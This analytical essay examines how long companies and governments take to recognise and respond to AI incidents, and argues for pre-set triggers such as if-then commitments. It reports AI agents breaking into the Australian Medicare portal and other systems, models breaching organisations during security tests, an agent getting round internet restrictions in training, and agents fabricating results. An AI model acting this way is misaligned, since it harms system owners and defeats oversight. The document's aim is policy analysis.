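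Documents released by the Australian government show how long OpenAI took to respond. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, which was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, until 2:42 a.m. on September 10. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American start date to the Australian end date, but the delay was 83 days on either calendar alone.

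The email went to an address where members of the public report security problems. Staff checked the inbox once a day, partly because it attracted hoaxes, so nobody saw the warning for almost 36 hours. After the weekend, they began to check whether the problem was real. They reported it to the national cyber security center on September 15, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. On September 23, in New York, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident and a taskforce.

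That announcement came 97 days after the agent's entry. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the entry and another 28 to tell the agency. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, and the public five days after that. The 28 days OpenAI took to tell the agency are the hardest part of the delay to defend. A company may have good reason to keep a security hole secret until somebody fixes it, but that hardly justifies keeping it from the website's owner.

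### Other incidents

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), so the first case was not public for three to four months. Anthropic reported in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside security tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

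Google had a similar incident in May, which it confirmed in September. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, describes Google's Gemini model getting into the systems of three companies during a security test. The report says this was believed to be the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's cases go back to April, so the public evidently doesn't hear of incidents in the order they happen.

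On September 20 an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI had announced the pause by September 25, five days after the incident. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. If that is the better explanation, OpenAI took much longer than five days to decide.

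In the table, the time to notice runs from the start of the incident. The other times run from the day the responder noticed, unless the table gives another starting point. A dash means there is no firm date.

| Incident and responder | Began | Time to notice | Time to tell those affected | Time to decide | Time to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face break-in, Hugging Face | July 11 | 0 to 2 days | Public told 3 days after it cut access | — | Access cut about 2.5 days after entry |
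| Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI | July 9 | 11 days | Same day | Up to 29 days to pause training | Tests blocked the same day, model fully shut down after 9 days |
| Medicare portal, OpenAI and Australia | June 18 | Up to 55 days | 28 days | 42 days until Australia announced a taskforce | AI safety law planned for 2027 |
| Security tests, Anthropic | April | — | Public told 3 to 4 months after the start | — | Pauses reported 32 days after disclosure |
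| Security test, Google | May | — | Public told 3 to 5 months after the start | — | — |
| Training run, OpenAI | September 20 | — | Public told within 5 days of the start | Within 5 days of the start | Affected run stopped, exact time unclear |

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on July 20, but Forlini reports that on July 28 the company was still promising to notify the owners of four other services where its agents had broken into accounts.

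### From separate responses to a collective one

Responding across the industry took longer than stopping tests at a single company, which doesn't require anyone else's agreement. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies released their open letter about pacing automated AI development. The break-in probably wasn't the letter's main cause, because the letter concerned the speed of research, and writing it and collecting signatures would have taken time.

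Amodei's call to pace the technology came on September 12, 53 days after the disclosure. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one part a company could promise without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

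On September 29 President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026), the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. These measures could help companies notice problems sooner, but they don't slow AI development. The accord couldn't have any effect until the companies put the controls in place and gave auditors access.

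The signing came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, but the accord had other causes, so those ten weeks don't show how long the industry needs to respond to an incident. The employees had published their letter 63 days before the signing, Amodei had called for a slower pace in an essay 17 days before, and Australia had announced the Medicare breach six days before. OpenAI had also paused training again. Depending on which event mattered most, the agreement lag could have been anywhere from about a week to more than two months. It could also have been longer than ten weeks if the signatories were reacting to something that happened before July.

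### Comparing the delays with the length of the window

Measured against the windows that people expect, some of these intervals are negligible and others are not.

| Interval | Days | Share of 6 months | Share of 12 months | Share of 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry into Hugging Face's systems to cutting access | 2.5 | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| OpenAI's September incident to its pause | up to 5 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
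| First recovered action to OpenAI's discovery | 11 | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| First recovered action to the training pause announced in August | 40 | 22% | 11% | 7% |
| OpenAI's disclosure to the White House accord | 70 | 38% | 19% | 13% |
| Entry into the Medicare portal to OpenAI's email | 83 | 45% | 23% | 15% |
| Entry into the Medicare portal to Albanese's announcement | 97 | 53% | 27% | 18% |
| Anthropic's first test incident to its disclosure | 91 to 120 | 50–66% | 25–33% | 17–22% |

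Delays were shortest when a company controlled the systems involved and had an obvious reason to act. They grew to months when a company had to search old records, tell another organization or agree with its rivals. Responding to the start of the critical period would require several organizations to act together, so ten weeks is probably a better guide to the delay than two and a half days.

These delays, however, were in dealing with discrete events. A break-in happens at a particular time, leaves records and has a victim who may notice it first. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 partly because Hugging Face had already investigated. If AI research gradually sped up inside one company, no outside victim would have matching records. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration came 13 months after the faster growth began. Another ten weeks to reach agreement would bring the delay to more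 than 15 months, longer than a 12-month window and about 85 percent of an 18-month one. The incidents are therefore better evidence about what happens after recognition than about how long recognition would take.

Some of the delays might be shorter in a real emergency. Staff had little reason to hurry over aggregate health statistics, and an official who believed that AI was about to escape human control would presumably not wait for the next daily inbox check. But the official would first have to believe it, and OpenAI's staff didn't realize how serious the June 27 alert was until weeks later.

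The list of incidents also leaves out every case that nobody has noticed. So does METR's count of 44 cases in which AI agents made up results, escaped from tests or did things their users didn't want, which The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Few of those 44 cases have a published chronology. OpenAI might never have found the Medicare case if the Hugging Face break-in hadn't prompted it to search its records.

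Incidents that take longest to notice are the most likely to be missing from the record, so the average known delay is too short. Suppose ten incidents happen every month from January to September, and developers notice half of them after one month and the other half after twelve. At the end of September, people would know of 40 of the 90 incidents. All 40 would have taken one month to notice, although the true average is six and a half months.

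## Does the delay shrink when events move faster?

The argument for triggers depends most on premise 3, that the total lag doesn't shrink in proportion to the window. AI was progressing at roughly the same pace in all of the 2026 incidents, so they can't show whether a response that takes ten weeks at that pace would still take about ten weeks if AI were changing ten times as fast. Evidence from recessions and the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that some delays shrink a great deal when events move faster and others hardly at all.

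### How much of the delay has to be fixed

A simple model divides the total lag L into a fixed part and a part that shrinks along with the window W:

L = a + bW.

Suppose the window lasts W months. People lose a months of it however fast events move, and a fraction b of it to delays that shrink in proportion to the window. The lag share is then a/W + b. Since b is the same for every window, only a can make the lag share rise as the window gets shorter.

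| Window W (months) | L if a = 2 and b = 0.15 (months) | Usable months | Lag share | Lag share if a = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 7.40 | 28.60 | 21% | 15% |
| 12 | 3.80 | 8.20 | 32% | 15% |
| 6 | 2.90 | 3.10 | 48% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.45 | 0.55 | 82% | 15% |

In this example, people respond three times as fast in the shortest window as in the longest, but they still lose most of the shortest window to delay. So premise 3 can be true even if an emergency makes everyone much quicker, as long as some of the delay is fixed.

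If none of the delay is fixed, the argument fails. Suppose a is zero and a trigger cuts b from 0.15 to 0.05. The trigger saves 3.6 months in a 36-month window but only about nine days in a three-month one. The trigger is still worth less in the short window (0.08) than in the long one (0.11) when we account for diminishing returns with the same logarithmic value as before.

The two parts could come from different kinds of work. Suppose AI speeds up research by a factor of s, and the window W is the 120/s months it takes to make a decade of progress. If the response needs 18 months of analysis and drafting at human speed, and AI speeds this up by the same factor, the work takes 18/s months, or 0.15 × W. The remaining two months are for meetings, votes and other things that AI can't speed up. In a 12-month window, the analysis and drafting take 1.8 months, and the rest still takes two months.

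The assumption that AI speeds up policy analysis as much as it speeds up AI research is optimistic, because the first automated researchers may be much worse at other work. People may also hesitate to rely on AI for advice about whether AI is dangerous.

### Why the delay might shrink

Observers need only a quarter as long to detect a speed-up that is twice as large, according to the detection formula. If doubling the speed-up also halves the window, detection takes up half as large a share of the window, for example 20 percent instead of 40 percent. This part of the recognition lag would shrink by more than premise 3 allows.

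However, the formula covers only the time evidence takes to build up. Somebody still has to collect the data, analyze it and persuade others. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on their assessment of Anthropic, and faster acceleration wouldn't have made the interviews much shorter.

Emergencies also make money and authority easier to get. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that fast AI progress could draw policymakers' attention and lead to reforms, and that better AI forecasting could help institutions adapt. But they expect some human and institutional responses to continue at their current pace, and warn that rushed restrictions could be too broad or unenforceable.

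*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) gives a more general reason for optimism. Schubert calls the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming "sleepwalk bias". His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and the fear that computers would break down in the year 2000. He thinks forecasters make this mistake partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and partly because they confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts.

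If Schubert is right, anyone who estimates L by imagining today's institutions reacting at today's speed will probably overestimate it. But he also lists five conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely: the catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react, the danger is hard to observe, voters have more immediate concerns, conflict or free-riding hinders the response, and the problem is technically harder than people thought. A short AI window could meet all five. Schubert names artificial general intelligence as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe, and he treats the bias as only one consideration among several.

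A reader of his post replied with counterexamples, including the Titanic, which took more than two and a half hours to sink while many lifeboats left partly empty. A greater sense of urgency could have filled the boats, but the ship carried too few for everyone on board.

### What keeps its own pace

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the mismatch between fast technology and slow people "asymmetric acceleration". The paper compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the last hundred years with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

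The paper also describes a Cuban missile crisis moving ten times as fast, which would have lasted 31 hours and given President Kennedy about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. He could have met that deadline, so the agreement lag can shrink a lot when a few people have the authority to decide. But his brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. A shorter lag can therefore lead to a worse response, and the model leaves out this effect.

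Some of the things that might make up the fixed part of the delay are easier to speed up than others. New chip factories and secure data centers take time to build, and skilled inspectors take time to train, whatever the government orders. Legislative timetables and notice periods for public meetings are rules that the people in charge can often suspend, though deciding to do so also takes time. Treaties are harder to hurry because no single government controls the timetable.

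### Dating recessions

The dating of US recessions offers a rare chance to compare one institution's delay across fast and slow events. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, decides the month when the economy peaked and a downturn began. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* gives the date of each decision, and NBER also publishes the length of each downturn.

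| Downturn began | Committee announced it | Delay (months) | Length of downturn (months) | Delay as share of length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| July 1981 | January 6, 1982 | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| July 1990 | April 25, 1991 | 9 | 8 | 113% |
| March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 | 2 | 200% |

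The committee took about 12 months to announce the downturn that began in December 2007 and about four months to announce the one that began in February 2020. The delay fell by two thirds, but the second downturn was only a ninth as long as the first. By the 2020 announcement, the economy had been growing again for about two months.

Fitting L = a + bW to the six downturns, where W is the length of the downturn, gives a fixed part a of 4.2 months and a slope b of 0.32. This is the pattern premise 3 requires. But with only six cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fixed part runs from about −1 to 10 months, so the data don't rule out a fixed part of zero.

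The committee took 15 months to announce the end of the 2020 downturn, from April 2020 to July 2021. It had taken just as long to announce the end of the previous one, from June 2009 to September 2010.

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the committee looks back at events and waits until it is confident that a recession has occurred. A steep fall provides that confidence sooner. But some of the evidence is quarterly, so the committee has to wait for the quarter to end however fast the economy is falling. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* also points out that statistics take time to compile.

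The committee also has little reason to hurry, because it records history and nobody needs its permission to act. Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion in March 2020, more than two months before the committee's announcement. The committee's delay is therefore a poor estimate of how long policymakers took to recognize the downturn. It better reflects how long careful experts take when they would rather be late than wrong. The people who judge whether AI research has taken off may have the same preference.

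### Britain in the spring of 2020

Covid-19 moved much faster than a recession. On January 3, 2020, England's deputy chief medical officer wrote to a senior scientific adviser that officials were tracking a mystery pneumonia in China, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. Yet Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, calls February "a lost month". Her statement on the inquiry's 2025 findings, in *Module 2 Report*, says the warning signs were there, but none of the UK's four governments sped up its response.

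Ordinary routine took up some of that month. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that the cabinet didn't meet during the half-term school holiday and that Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meeting of the government's emergency committee in February. The government could have removed both delays at once if it had felt any urgency.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives the later dates. By March 13 it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. The government advised people to avoid social contact on March 16 and ordered a lockdown on March 23. Recognition took 70 days counting from the January email, or 41 days counting from the start of February, when the danger was easier to see. The lockdown decision took another ten days.

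The epidemic's speed helped recognition less than the detection formula implies. Chris Whitty, then England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the country had reported only 590 cases and 10 deaths by about March 12, 2020. He thought people couldn't grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large. If cases double every four days, 590 become about 75,000 in four weeks.

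The experts also needed time to agree. HuffPost's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy* reports that some modeling groups had earlier estimated a shorter, realistic doubling time, but the government's modeling committee never adopted it as the consensus. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), one modeler says the advisers sometimes lost time by requiring comparable estimates from several independent groups. This sensibly protects against error, but it adds a delay that doesn't depend on how fast the virus spreads. The same witness put the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. At that rate, infections grow at least fivefold during a ten-day decision, although people were already cutting their contacts before the lockdown.

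Mobilization was the quickest step. The government used existing public health law, which Hallett says allowed rapid action but led to fragmented decisions and less parliamentary scrutiny. The law provided the power to order a lockdown, but none of the four governments had planned how to run one or how to end it.

### What a week was worth

The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that this would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), whose model gives 48,600 deaths by July 1, 2020 with the actual dates and 25,600 with a lockdown a week earlier, a reduction of 47 percent. The range for the earlier lockdown is 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, so it could have saved about 10,000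 to 33,000 lives. With a lockdown a week later, the model gives 132,800 deaths, so another week of delay would have added more than three times as many deaths as the earlier lockdown would have prevented.

The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter of February 2026, that the inquiry's executive summary had presented the result as established fact and misdescribed what the model compared. The model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, so the 23,000 deaths reflect a week's delay in both. The inquiry's secretary accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was too definite but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

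Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports two Oxford academics' objection that the model can't separate the effect of the law from what people were already doing voluntarily. The objection matters less for estimating the total harm from delay, because a government that raised the alarm sooner would probably have changed voluntary behavior sooner too.

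Another modeling study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also moved both sets of measures forward by a week. It found about 34,000 fewer deaths by June 1 and a full lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. The two models give different numbers, but in both, acting a week earlier made a very large difference.

### The second wave

By the autumn of 2020, recognition should have taken almost no time. Scientists had predicted a second wave since early in the pandemic, and the country had far better data and testing. The governments were late again, this time mostly because they were slow to decide what to do.

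| Response | Recognition | Decision | Putting it into effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, March 2020 | 41 to 70 days | 10 days | Almost immediate |
| Wales, autumn 2020 | Little or none | 18 days from advice to lockdown | Included in the 18 days |
| England, autumn 2020 | Little or none | About a month | 5 days |

The Welsh government received advice on October 5 that Wales needed further restrictions, and began a two-week lockdown on October 23. The inquiry thinks a short lockdown in England in late September or early October could have shortened or perhaps avoided England's later lockdown, which was announced on October 31 and took effect on November 5.

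The decision took less time in the first wave, which grew faster than the second. This is evidence that part of the agreement lag shrinks under pressure. However, governments in the autumn also faced a public tired of restrictions and knew more about the harm a lockdown does, so speed may not explain the whole difference. Scotland had the same warning and quickly introduced strict local measures, which, according to Hallett, spared it a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

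Experience did eventually help. When the Delta variant appeared in 2021, all four governments postponed their plans to lift restrictions. By then they had been through several lockdowns, whereas people facing a short AI window might not get a second attempt.

### Vaccines in under a year

Vaccines are the best counterexample to a fixed delay. Discovering, developing and approving a new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years (Hallett, *Module 4 Chair's Statement*). The UK licensed its first Covid-19 vaccine at least ten times faster, on December 2, 2020 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), 11 months after the email about the mystery pneumonia.

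Early funding and decades of earlier research made it possible to develop a vaccine in 11 months. The UK government funded a wide range of candidates before anyone knew which would work, expecting some to fail, and set up a taskforce that could make decisions quickly. The earlier research included work on mRNA vaccines, many of which scientists had first designed against cancer. Much of the work that usually takes 10 to 20 years was already done when the pandemic began, so the 11 months understate the total development time.

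Most of those 11 months also fall outside L as defined here. Funding the work and setting up the taskforce were mobilization, while developing and testing the vaccine was the work itself. Vaccines show that money can shorten both mobilization and the work, but they provide little evidence about recognition or agreement. Even 11 months was too long for the first two waves. England went back into lockdown in January 2021, though by July almost 87 percent of its adults had received at least one dose. A protective project that took 11 months would finish five months after a six-month AI window closed.

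Across these cases, mobilization delays shrank the most, at least where the money, legal powers and basic research already existed. Decisions sped up under pressure, but even the fastest took days or weeks while the epidemic multiplied. Recognition delays shrank the least consistently. The NBER committee recognized the start of a steep recession sooner, though not in proportion to its steepness. British officials lost most of their time because they didn't see how fast the epidemic was growing.

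This makes it unlikely that the fixed part of the delay is zero for AI, but it doesn't establish its size. If the fixed part is two weeks, it adds only 8 percentage points to the lag share in a six-month window, and premise 3 adds little to the case for triggers. If it is two months, it adds 33 points. The ten weeks from OpenAI's disclosure to the White House accord make two months plausible when several companies and a government have to agree, but nobody was treating the situation as an emergency.

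### Starting before the window opens

All of this assumes that the response begins when the window does. People who expect the window may start earlier. Strictly speaking, nobody can accept that the window has started before it has, but they can act on a forecast, which makes the recognition lag zero or, in effect, negative. If they start h months early, then

L = a + bW − h,

or zero if that is negative. A three-month head start turns the lag shares of 21, 32, 48 and 82 percent into 12, 7, 0 and 0 percent. The pattern reverses, and people lose less of a short window than of a long one.

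This is a serious objection to premise 3, and the behavior of some people in AI already supports it. Anthropic arranged METR's assessment months ahead because it expected further acceleration, and employees of AI companies have asked for work on pacing tools. But preparing early helps only if the people and institutions whose consent or resources the response needs also prepare. Although British scientists expected the second wave, the Welsh government took 18 days to act on their advice.

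The head start may also shrink. If AI progress is faster before the window as well as during it, the early signs appear closer to the opening. Suppose people start one tenth of the window's length in advance, which is 3.6 months for a 36-month window and nine days for a three-month one. This reduces b from 0.15 to 0.05 but doesn't change the fixed two months, so the lag share still rises from 11 percent in the longest window to 72 percent in the shortest. To remove the fixed part, people have to start a fixed number of months ahead, when the signs of a fast takeoff may still be too weak to convince anyone who doesn't already expect one.

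## What a trigger set in advance does to each delay

People can agree on how to respond if the window opens without agreeing on whether it will. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research next year can make the same conditional promise as someone who expects this never to happen, because the skeptic doesn't expect to have to keep it. A trigger set in advance therefore lets people do some of the arguing and preparing before the window opens, when delay does less harm.

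### If-then commitments

The best-known triggers in AI are if-then commitments, in which a developer or government promises to take a specific measure if an AI system shows a specific capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains the idea, which Karnofsky helped METR develop in 2023. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted the idea.

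His main example is an AI model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice he has in mind has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model has the "tripwire capability" if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, which he suggests could mean more than 10 percent. Its developer may then release it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even keep it.

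Testing for this capability directly would involve making weapons, so developers use easier tests instead. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the response starts once tests show the capability is near.

Faster progress makes a buffer shorter. Suppose a developer leaves a buffer of what used to be six months of progress for a four-month security upgrade. If progress then speeds up fivefold, its models cross the buffer in about five weeks and the upgrade finishes almost three months late. Karnofsky's version avoids this only because the developer has to pause until the safeguards are ready.

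In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six capabilities that might justify such commitments. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and describe if-then commitments as a key part of them. Most of the frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behavior. Some also cover automated AI research, which is closest to the start of the window. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

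### What a complete trigger contains

Even when a condition and a response are written down, people can lose weeks arguing over who checks the condition and who has to act. A complete trigger specifies six things in advance. The example here is invented.

| Part | Example for automated AI research | Question it settles before the window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | How fast the company's best internal models are improving | Which evidence counts? |
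| Evaluator | An outside organization that tests those models every month | Whose measurements do people accept? |
| Threshold | The evaluator can't rule out that the pace has doubled within a year | How much evidence is enough? |
| Person who must act | The company's head of safety or a named deputy | Who has the authority? |
| Response | No new large training runs for 60 days, and 30 percent of computing power for safety research | What happens next? |
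| Review date | Every six months, and 30 days after the trigger fires | When do people correct the trigger or end the response? |

A threshold needs a standard of evidence as well as a number. METR's main measurement of Anthropic's speed-up was just below a factor of 2, with a range that extended well above it. A trigger that required a best estimate above 2 would not have fired, but one that fired whenever the evaluator couldn't rule out a factor of 2 would have. Several developers used the more cautious standard in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold.

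Many proposals leave out at least one of the six parts. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* calls for an international agreement built on if-then commitments, but it leaves AI safety institutes to decide when AI has come too close to escaping control. The commenter harfe objected that this postpones the crucial details. The objection is fair, but making a named institute responsible for setting the threshold is still better than leaving it to nobody, provided the institute finishes before the window opens. Karnofsky notes that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose safeguards case by case, so managers who recognized a danger would still have had to agree on what to do.

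### Calling a meeting or starting a response

Some triggers only require people to consult each other. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues summarize, a high risk score at Nvidia leads to a detailed risk assessment that a manager or committee must approve. If a model at OpenAI reaches the "Critical" level, however, the company must halt further development until specified safeguards are in place.

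In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These triggers would help people recognize the window, but people would still have to agree on a response.

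A consultation trigger saves some time because the right people meet sooner, but they still have all their old reasons to wait for each other. When a trigger starts a response instead, the response goes ahead even if they can't agree, and anyone who objects has to persuade the others to stop it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a trigger set in advance could work if the US government ran a single project to build AGI. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it to internal reviewers within an hour. If the reviewers found the threat credible,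 it would go to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and training could resume only after the technical team had made an evidence-based case that it was safe.

She also recommends regular drills and setting the thresholds for reporting a capability well below those for pausing. One of her precedents is CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the US president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That saving is impressive for a military emergency but negligible beside delays of months. CRITIC also speeds up only messages that someone has already recognized as important. On-call staff at OpenAI saw the June 27 alert but let the tests continue.

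Her project would have one chain of command and no American competitors. Separate companies would each have to delegate this authority, and none would want its own trigger to fire first.

### A 12-month window, lag by lag

Suppose the window lasts 12 months and, without a trigger, recognition takes three months, agreement three and mobilization two. That leaves four usable months. The table adds one improvement at a time and also shows how much of a six-month window would remain after the same delays. All the inputs are invented.

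| Arrangement | Recognition (months) | Agreement (months) | Mobilization (months) | Usable months out of 12 | Usable months out of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trigger | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Consultation trigger | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Delegated authority to act | 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 6.75 | 0.75 |
| Resources held ready | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 8.25 | 2.25 |
| Agreed standard of evidence | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 3.75 |

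The complete trigger cuts the total lag from 8 months to 2.25 months. The consultation trigger saves only one month. Delegated authority saves much more because the group has already chosen the response, so the named person needs only about a week to check the evidence and give the order.

In the 12-month window, each improvement adds the same amount of usable time whether or not the others are in place. In the six-month window, the amount depends on the others, so a half-finished trigger that is quite useful in a long window can be useless in a short one. Ready resources alone, or an agreed standard of evidence alone, would leave a lag of 6.5 months and therefore no usable time. Delegated authority alone would leave 0.75 months of usable time, and all three together would leave 3.75 months.

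The complete trigger adds 5.75 usable months to the 12-month window and 3.75 to the six-month window. Under the logarithmic value function used earlier, though, it adds more value in the six-month window (1.56) than in the 12-month one (0.77).

Delegated authority would also save less time if some mobilization could happen during the negotiations. If 1.5 of the two months of mobilization could, the total lag without a trigger would be 6.5 months instead of 8. Delegating authority would cut that only to five months, because the order would come before the staff and computing power were ready. This saves 1.5 months instead of 2.75, so an organization that speeds up its decisions also needs resources on standby to get the full benefit.

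### How sure to be before acting

A trigger that starts a response without a meeting will sometimes start it when the window hasn't opened. Let p be the probability that the window has begun, B the gain from acting now instead of waiting if it has, and C the cost of a false alarm. On average, acting is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which means that

p > C / (B + C).

If B is nine times C, the threshold is a 10 percent probability. A trigger that always fired at that probability would be wrong nine times out of ten and still break even. Detection theory shows how much delay comes with fewer false alarms, but people need B and C to decide whether to accept that delay.

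The length of the window affects the bar mainly through B. Suppose acting now means a total lag of one month, while waiting for better evidence means a lag of four. The next table compares the bar under diminishing returns (the logarithmic function with C = 0.1) with the bar when every month is worth 1 and C = 1.

| Window (months) | Bar with diminishing returns | Bar if every month is worth the same |
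| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 53% | 25% |
| 12 | 26% | 25% |
| 6 | 13% | 25% |
| 4 | 7% | 25% |
| 2 | 13% | 50% |
| 1 | acting gains nothing | acting gains nothing |

A shorter window lowers the bar when the months lost by waiting are worth more. If every month is worth the same, the bar doesn't move until the window is shorter than four months, and then it rises because there is less time left to save.

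False alarms may also do more harm when AI is moving faster. If rivals progress twice as fast, a company that stops for a month by mistake falls twice as far behind. With diminishing returns, doubling C in the six-month window raises the bar from 13 to 22 percent, slightly below the 26 percent for the 12-month window.

Steps that do little harm and are easy to reverse lower the threshold for acting further. Suppose a three-month halt in training gains 10 if the window has begun and loses 5 if it hasn't. The halt is then worthwhile if the probability that the window has begun is above 33 percent. If a review after two weeks can reliably identify a false alarm and end the halt, the mistake loses only about 0.8 and the threshold falls to 7 percent. This is a good reason to let junior staff order a short halt while the board controls long ones. The threshold falls less if the review is unreliable,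 or if the company can't easily recover from even a short halt.

Some steps have a small enough downside to take without a trigger. If extra tests have a downside of 0.1 and a benefit of 3 when the window is real, anyone who thinks the window is more than about 3 percent likely to be real should order them now.

People will disagree about B and C. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favor large companies over small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so people tend to underestimate C. Sarma and colleagues also warn that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. In the formula, someone who treats B as unlimited will act at any probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma" and add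 that early action can entrench measures that don't work. An ineffective measure has a small B, so it needs a high probability threshold even when the danger is enormous.

### When a rival breaks a pause

Triggers also matter after a pause has begun, because one side may secretly resume development. In symbols, Gan's condition for the leading country to stay ahead of a follower that cheats is

D + ℓ < T,

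where D is the detection time, ℓ the response time and T the follower's catch-up time. The leader also stays ahead if the pause is due to end before the follower can catch up.

The follower begins six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Most of its early progress comes from copying the leader's advances, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can do more research from its first day of cheating.

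| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Catch-up time (months) | Time left for detection if the response takes two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 8.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 6.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 3.74 |

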